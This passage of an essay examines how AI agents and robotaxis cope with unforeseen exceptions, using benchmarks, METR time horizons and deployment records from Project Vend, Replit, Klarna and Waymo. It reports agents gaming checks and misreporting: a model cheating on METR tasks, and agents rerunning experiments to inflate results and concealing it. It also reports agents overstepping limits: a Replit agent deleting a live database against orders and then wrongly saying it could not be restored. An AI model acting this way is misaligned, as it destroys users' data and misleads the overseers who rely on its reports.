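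Tests of this kind are becoming more thorough. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, changed inputs and injected faults, because earlier tests of tool use mostly reported one attempt under ideal conditions. *ToolBottleneckBench* lists ten useful properties of such tests and finds that no earlier benchmark has more than five. It describes AFT-Bench, which keeps the task, fault, agent and model the same and changes only the interface through which the agent uses its tools. If performance improves with a better interface, the original failure was not due to a limit of the model, and a programmer may be able to fix it quickly.

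Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model check the agents' work on the airline tasks for four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common kind for all the models was an incorrect charge or refund. Many of these were probably ordinary arithmetic errors, which would be a concern even in routine cases.

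### Knowing when to stop or ask

An agent that can't resolve a case can still avoid a silent failure by recognising that it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task, then checked the answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so an agent that says it is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on the tasks the agent got right than on those it got wrong, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

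Good calibration alone won't help a company find mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. If it states 99% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 100 to check. With perfect discrimination, the agent would have lower confidence in every wrong invoice than in any correct one, so a person who reviewed the 500 invoices with the lowest confidence would find all 100 mistakes. With no discrimination, the reviewer would find five on average. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

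Tests of factual knowledge measure willingness to abstain more directly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, so abstaining or giving a partial answer lowers the rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%.

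A low rate doesn't require a strong model, since the much smaller LFM3-1.7B scored 8%. A model with excellent knowledge can also have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on more than half of the 21% that it couldn't answer correctly.

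Which behaviour is better depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a hand-over. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would get 12 wrong and leave nine unanswered or partly answered. A hypothetical cautious model that can answer only 50 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest would get two wrong and leave 48 for a person. Fable 5.2 makes ten more mistakes but saves 39 hand-overs, so it is cheaper as long as a mistake costs less than about four times as much as a hand-over. In accounts payable, where a wrong payment costs hundreds of dollars and a question takes 15 minutes, the cautious model would often be the better choice.

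The best net scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The score of 67 in late 2026 came on a harder version, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Models score almost the same on the test's private questions as on its public ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gain.

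Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also revised the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Buyers can't compare these rates directly with those from AA-Omniscience, which is a different test.

Declining to answer a question is easier than noticing that a document is missing halfway through a job and asking for it. In AA-Omniscience the model has nobody to ask, and METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. In τ-bench the agent can question the customer, but the all-of-*k* score depends only on the final database. An agent that never asked for the booking number scores zero, and so does one that asked for it but refunded the wrong amount. The confidence ratings come after the agent has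 finished, when it may already have sent the payment. Good discrimination suggests that an agent could know when to ask, but testing this would require removing a necessary fact from the task and recording what the agent does next.

### Teams of agents

Companies often divide work among several agents. This makes it more likely that one will notice a problem, but it also lets each agent leave the problem to another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting scenarios based on real US federal enforcement actions and two involved software engineering, according to *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a commentary on the study. The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics.

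On all 12 tasks, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In a scenario about loan profits, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. These tasks set profit against ethics, so the scores don't directly measure exception handling. A single agent that earns almost nothing may also be too cautious to be useful.

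*Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* attributes the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which would also affect how agents handle exceptions. In accounts payable, for example, one agent might read invoices, a second match them and a third release payments, with each assuming that the supplier's review flag is another agent's job. Companies have long dealt with the same weakness in human teams by making one person responsible. If this explanation is right, such failures may result more from how the work is organised than from the limits of the model.

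### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks must be for an AI agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The table gives figures from METR's data as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded them in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
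| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

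The 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons, a wider gap than a constant risk of failure per minute would produce. But METR finds that both have grown at similar rates, with the 50% horizon doubling about every 129 days. If the trend continues, in about eight to fourteen months the best agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that today's best agents finish half the time.

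METR's 80% horizon gives a more hopeful picture than Rabanser and colleagues' scores, mainly because Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy, while the horizon rises whenever the agent becomes more accurate. The horizon is more relevant to a company counting wrong payments, but consistency and discrimination matter more to one deciding which payments a person should check. An 80% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised payments. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

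METR (2026) found that errors in the estimated task lengths probably make the 80% horizons look too short and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long, so the true gap between the two may be narrower than the table suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

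The growth rate of the time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

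By mid-2026 the test also had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR (2026) also detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same basic agent setup. Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, according to R&D World, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. For a user, a successful cheat is a kind of silent failure, since the agent delivers something that passes the check without having done the work.

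Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google have reported for work by their own staff. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolations are estimates rather than METR measurements, and employees may give harder work to better models, which would lower the companies' figures, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain by such effects alone.

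The newest models also struggle with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. The result doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from unforeseen situations, because an agent may also fall short if it lacks background that every employee has or if its writing isn't good enough.

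### Work without a known answer

ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI agents handle situations they have never seen. It has 135 hand-made environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. An article by Machine Heart gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, while people solved every environment. At the time, these scores strongly supported the claim that novelty itself makes AI agents fail, but within months OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the company's new model.

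This limit disappeared so quickly that it was clearly temporary. The score doesn't show how Astra would handle a strange invoice, because a puzzle gives feedback on each move and has a definite solution. But the earlier scores can no longer support the argument that AI models can't cope with unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also reports that Astra did new work in mathematics by helping to solve long-standing open problems.

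Agents have done less well at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a technique for post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that technique. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

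Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at similar running times the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both agents wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of automating it. The agents had run out of good ideas on a hard task, not met a sudden exception, and reporting that would have been far more useful.

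Knowing the answer didn't fully solve the problem either, because the models also had trouble carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after several bad results. Epoch tested only a few models on one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

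A second test supports the same conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. They may have favoured their own approach, but they knew the questions better than any outside reviewer could.

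METR has started to test judgement as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the best recent test designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

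The successes differ from the failures less in how new the work is than in how easily someone can check it. A computer can check a proof or a puzzle solution in seconds. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of such problems and reward it automatically for each correct answer, which they can't do if the quality of a result becomes clear only months later. Business exceptions can be of either kind. If a goods receipt changes, a program can recompute the amount the company owes. But if a supplier splits into two companies, which one to pay, if either, may depend on a contract dispute that a court will settle next year.

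### Surprises that somebody planned

A benchmark's designers invent every surprise in it and specify the correct answer. These surprises can still be new to the agent's developers, especially if the test is private. A good benchmark can therefore measure how an agent handles situations its developers didn't plan for.

A controlled test can't show how often such situations arise, or whether its designer thought of the right ones. The Good–Turing estimate needs cases drawn from a company's own work, but a benchmark's designer chooses the mix. Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20%, and acknowledge that their changes represent only some of the shifts an agent would face in practice. An agent that passes may still fail on kinds of cases the test left out, and its score can't be used to estimate how many such kinds there are.

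Benchmarks also leave out some of the most important cases because each task needs a correct answer. If two experienced accountants would disagree about whom to pay, a benchmark's author will probably drop the case or rewrite it until one answer is clearly right. Agents may therefore look better on benchmarks than they would in real use, where ambiguous cases remain. But flawed answer keys, like those in the discarded airline tasks, can make agents look worse.

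Surprises also become less useful as tests as developers see them and train on similar ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat tests over time and keep generating new variants by renaming fields, reordering data or changing the fault rate. This would make it harder for a model to memorise particular tasks. But the kinds of change would still come from a list, as they did for the sentinels that Klein and Dellarocas built in the 1990s. The list would include a supplier splitting into two companies only if someone had already thought of that possibility.

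## The record of AI agents and robotaxis in use

Records of use can reveal problems that benchmarks leave out, because nobody designs the surprises a system meets at work. But companies choose which records to publish, and few sort failures by cause. The records up to late 2026 include some clear cases of unforeseen exceptions, but people more often stepped in because of poor routine work, missing permissions, bad planning or a wish to decide for themselves. Waymo's robotaxis have come closest to full autonomy, and their best-known breakdown began with a kind of event the company had prepared for.

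### An AI agent that ran a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers through the office messaging service. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

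The agent lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

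Tungsten cubes were an unusual product for an office shop, but the agent's mistake was an ordinary one, because a shop also needs to know what everyday goods like crisps cost. The strangest episode began at the end of March, when the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The episode didn't involve an odd request, and Anthropic never found out what had triggered it.

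Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Weekly losses largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

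Anthropic also added a second agent to supervise the shopkeeper as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, a problem Littlewood and Strigini also discussed in separately written programs.

With routine trade mostly under control, the remaining failures were more unusual. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents liked the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds before another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage and beyond the agent's authority. During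 a vote on a name for the chief-executive agent, an employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had backed one option. The shopkeeper ended up declaring an employee the actual head of the business.

The onion contract is one of the clearest unforeseen exceptions in these records. There was no sign of a problem, and both agents missed it. Most human shopkeepers would probably have missed it too, since few people have heard of the law. The shop avoided the mistake because many colleagues were reading its messages and one of them happened to know the law. The customers were also trying to trick the agent, so it must have met exceptions far more often than an ordinary shop does. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which would explain the needless discounts as well as the bad contracts.

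Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the vending machine had done so well that it became a bit boring, and that he didn't think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The same article describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break a newer agent. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed official approval. But it lost track of ordinary orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the journalists' conference. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about exceptions, since the agent handled the tricks but had trouble with the volume of routine work.

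Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had trouble dealing with a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs had to tell the agent to look up its own rules. It then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop had not made a profit by August 2026, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September that it was still losing money and that its staff were content.

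### When coding agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more work than a single shop, mostly through Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measures how often users interrupt a turn, which is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. People who had used the tool for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session at the higher rate would have a 61% chance of at least one.

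Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking permission, automatically approving all actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Both trends would make sense if people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when they see something wrong. Part of the change may occur simply because the tool asks for approval by default and people take time to change the setting.

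The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, where it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the five most common reasons for each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
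|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
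| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent made 71% of its stops to get a preference, a clearer request, access or permission. Even with a much better model, the user would still have to supply a password or say which of two sound designs they prefer. Exceptions may account for some of these stops and some of the corrections, but no category counts them separately. The numbers also exclude silent failures, since a user can't interrupt a mistake that nobody has noticed.

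Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. The agents' longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well as capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

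If Anthropic is right, many people supervise agents out of caution or habit, which would count against the claim about exceptions. But some of that caution is sensible, because a user who gives Claude Opus 4.5 a task as long as its 50% horizon should expect it to fail half the time.

Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to keep people involved too. About 73% of their agents' actions showed some sign of a person in the loop. This is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because approving every step of a long job is impractical. If companies assigned people based on fear of exceptions, we would expect more human involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones.

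Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, and nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a result before relying on it. Mistakes in accounts payable are harder to catch or undo. The data also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and use has grown since. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

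### A deleted database

Averages like these can hide a single very damaging action. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build and host software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin, who documented the episode publicly as it happened, had told the agent to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

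The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing an empty query result. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but if this one is right, a small surprise did set off the failure. Even so, the agent did not need to understand the surprise to respond correctly, because it had been explicitly told not to change anything. The false statement about the data could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it.

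Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Programmers have used this kind of separation for decades to protect live data from inexperienced colleagues, and it works without any improvement in the agent's judgement.

### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

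Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the standard example of AI replacing customer-service staff, and then of a company regretting it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. If the assistant took the easy chats and left the difficult ones to people, much of that difference would be due to the chats being easier.

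In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. This was a partial rollback at most, because Klarna kept its AI assistant, which by November 2025 was doing the work of 853 human agents by the company's own count. Klarna didn't say whether the quality problem came from unusual cases or from mediocre answers to common questions. Some customers may also have wanted to talk to a person regardless of quality.

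Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could stay, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed their roles.

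Even the bank's own number looks too small for its plan. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the work of roughly nine people on a 38-hour week. Longer calls or other savings might have made up the difference, but the bank said it had misjudged the workload and didn't mention any case that the bot couldn't handle. Public pressure from the union also helps explain why the bank reversed itself within weeks, when a company without a union might have relied on overtime.

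### Remote assistance at Waymo

City streets are among the most open settings in which machines work, so the claim about exceptions should apply there if it applies anywhere. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in cars without drivers. By August 2026 it was deploying them in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

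A car can request help from a remote worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer specific questions, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team in the United States handles more complex work, such as dealing with the emergency services after a collision. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

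In 2026, Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their cars ask for help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing does limit how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves an average of less than 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride, even if the staff never took a break.

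The limit is on staff time rather than the number of requests, so the same staff could answer about ten questions per ride if each took ten seconds. The cars may also send more requests than people answer. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* summarises a letter in which Waymo says that the software resolves most of its own requests before a person responds.

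Waymo is not fully autonomous in the strict sense, because it keeps people on call. But it has one such person for about 43 cars, while a taxi company would need at least one driver for each car on the road. A system that does need people may therefore need very few of them.

The remote workers also make mistakes. According to federal investigators cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report, which is critical of the industry, suggests that the worker may have lacked an American driving licence or seen outdated images, but it has no evidence for either. The premise that people handle exceptions better doesn't account for cases like this one, which a person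 on call made worse.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. The blackout was a common-cause event, one that creates exceptions in many systems at once. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars stood still for two minutes or more.

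The cars' procedure was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than people could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

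Some stalled cars then blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately. The city's emergency staff also had trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

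SFCTA reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car in person. The streets were already gridlocked, and SFMTA, the agency that runs the city's streets and public transport, told the state regulator that the cars' total effect was difficult to measure.

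The power outage was "not an edge case", the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), because California loses power all the time. Waymo had a working procedure for a single dark traffic light but hadn't prepared for so many at once. It had been through smaller power cuts and could have imagined a larger one.

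The usual way to handle exceptions is to keep people on call, but here the cars got stuck because they were waiting for people to respond. We don't know how many of the 7,000 successful crossings needed a confirmation, so we can't say how the cars would have done without help. Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars request confirmation less often. It updated the fleet's software with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also set up a system for ranking urgent problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

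Even with the update, somebody has to fetch a car that won't move, and firefighters need to reach a person who can act. Under a state law, companies have until 1 July 2026 to start answering first responders within 30 seconds. At a city hearing in March, Waymo wouldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, KQED reports. The safety researcher Philip Koopman suggested to Axios that the company hold mock disaster drills, which would test the new arrangement before the next power cut.

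### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars have had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers have, according to KQED. If that is roughly right, it is the strongest evidence in this field against the claim that exceptions prevent machines from working alone. Human drivers also face exceptions, such as children chasing balls and lorries shedding their loads, and by this measure they handle the mix of routine and exceptional driving much worse than Waymo's cars do.

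There is now enough driving to take such comparisons seriously. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by December 2025, and by February 2026 it was adding over four million a week. The December total is already far more than Kalra and Paddock thought necessary for comparing injuries. At February's pace, the fleet would reach the 275 million miles they thought necessary for comparing deaths by about the end of October 2026, though that threshold assumes no fatal crashes.

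The 88% figure comes from Waymo, and part of it may have little to do with driving skill. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, Hubbard reports, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Remote staff also help the cars, so the record doesn't show how safe the cars would be on their own. *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) describes the record in October as improving, with caveats.

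Crash rates also leave out some of the trouble robotaxis cause. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, for example, does not affect the crash rate. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The Star reports that as robotaxis spread to new cities, they still meet situations for which they have no set response.

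*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 of the cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Roadworks are a familiar exception, so this was another failure to handle something the designers knew about. During the power cut, cars had waited at dark junctions for help that many of them may not have needed, whereas at the closed ramps they drove on when they should have stopped.

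### Abandoned projects

S&P Global Market Intelligence found in a 2025 survey that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. People often cite such figures as evidence that agents don't work, but the survey covered AI projects of every kind, many of which never got past a trial. Companies most often named cost, data privacy and security as obstacles.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. Headlines often report this prediction as if the cancellations had already happened. Gartner also complained that many vendors were relabelling ordinary chatbots as agents, so some of the projects it expects to be cancelled may not involve an agent.

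Neither source lists exceptions as a reason. Exceptions could still contribute to the reasons listed, since a project in which people have to check every result will have unclear business value. But an expensive model or a badly chosen task would have the same effect. A survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that the agents companies use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Such agents meet fewer exceptions. Volkswagen similarly limited exceptions by sending its special cars to a separate line.

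### Who reports successes and failures

Companies have reasons to hide how much help their machines need. Three weeks after the power cut, Waymo still hadn't said how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced that it had replaced 700 human agents. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported that Andon Labs' businesses ran without any human decision-makers, but two months later people at the lab had to remind one of the AI agents of its own attendance policy and review the dismissal.

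The bias toward reporting failures is just as strong. An agent that declares an employee to be its chief executive makes a much better story than one that restocks the fridge correctly for six months. The unions that publicised the problems at Commonwealth Bank and Waymo had jobs to protect, though the bank conceded the point. Anthropic gains from showing that its models are capable and that it is candid about their faults, and its staff spent months trying to produce funny failures. Nobody has published a count of the agents that people use every day without incident, or of the wrong payments that companies quietly wrote off.

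### Compared with the factories

Several of these reversals resemble those in the factories, where untested machines, missed cost targets and imprecise routine work did more documented damage than unforeseen events. Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before it knew how much work the bot would take over, just as GM opened Hamtramck before anyone knew whether its robots worked. Klarna complained about quality, much as Boeing complained about rework. Companies rarely cite product variety, which caused so much trouble in Hall 54, as a reason for these reversals. A language model can switch from a refund to a change of address without the two-hour changeover that a machine tool might need.

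The companies have also been able to fix their systems without withdrawing them. Volkswagen took 14 years to replace the layout of Hall 54, while Waymo took only days to begin changing how its whole fleet handled power cuts. Any particular weakness in an agent is therefore more likely to be temporary. But thousands of cars running the same software can also make the same mistake on the same evening, whereas a badly threaded screw in Wolfsburg stopped one line.

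## Experiments on people who take over from machines

A person on call for an AI agent sees few of its cases, because they step in only when the agent escalates a case or somebody notices a mistake. The people in DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment, most of whom bought the flour, had no machine to rely on and knew the decision was theirs. The fourth premise supports keeping people on call only if they handle exceptions better than the agent even after months of watching it get things right.

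Psychologists have studied this situation for decades, mostly with process plants, aircraft and cars in mind. People who watch reliable machines often miss failures, though how often depends on what else they have to do. Some of the evidence that they also lose their skills is weaker than is often assumed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is mainly about process plants, where operators keep variables such as temperature and pressure within limits. Its argument is based on other people's studies.

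It begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. In the accounts department, handling the 20 unforeseen invoices would be one such task.

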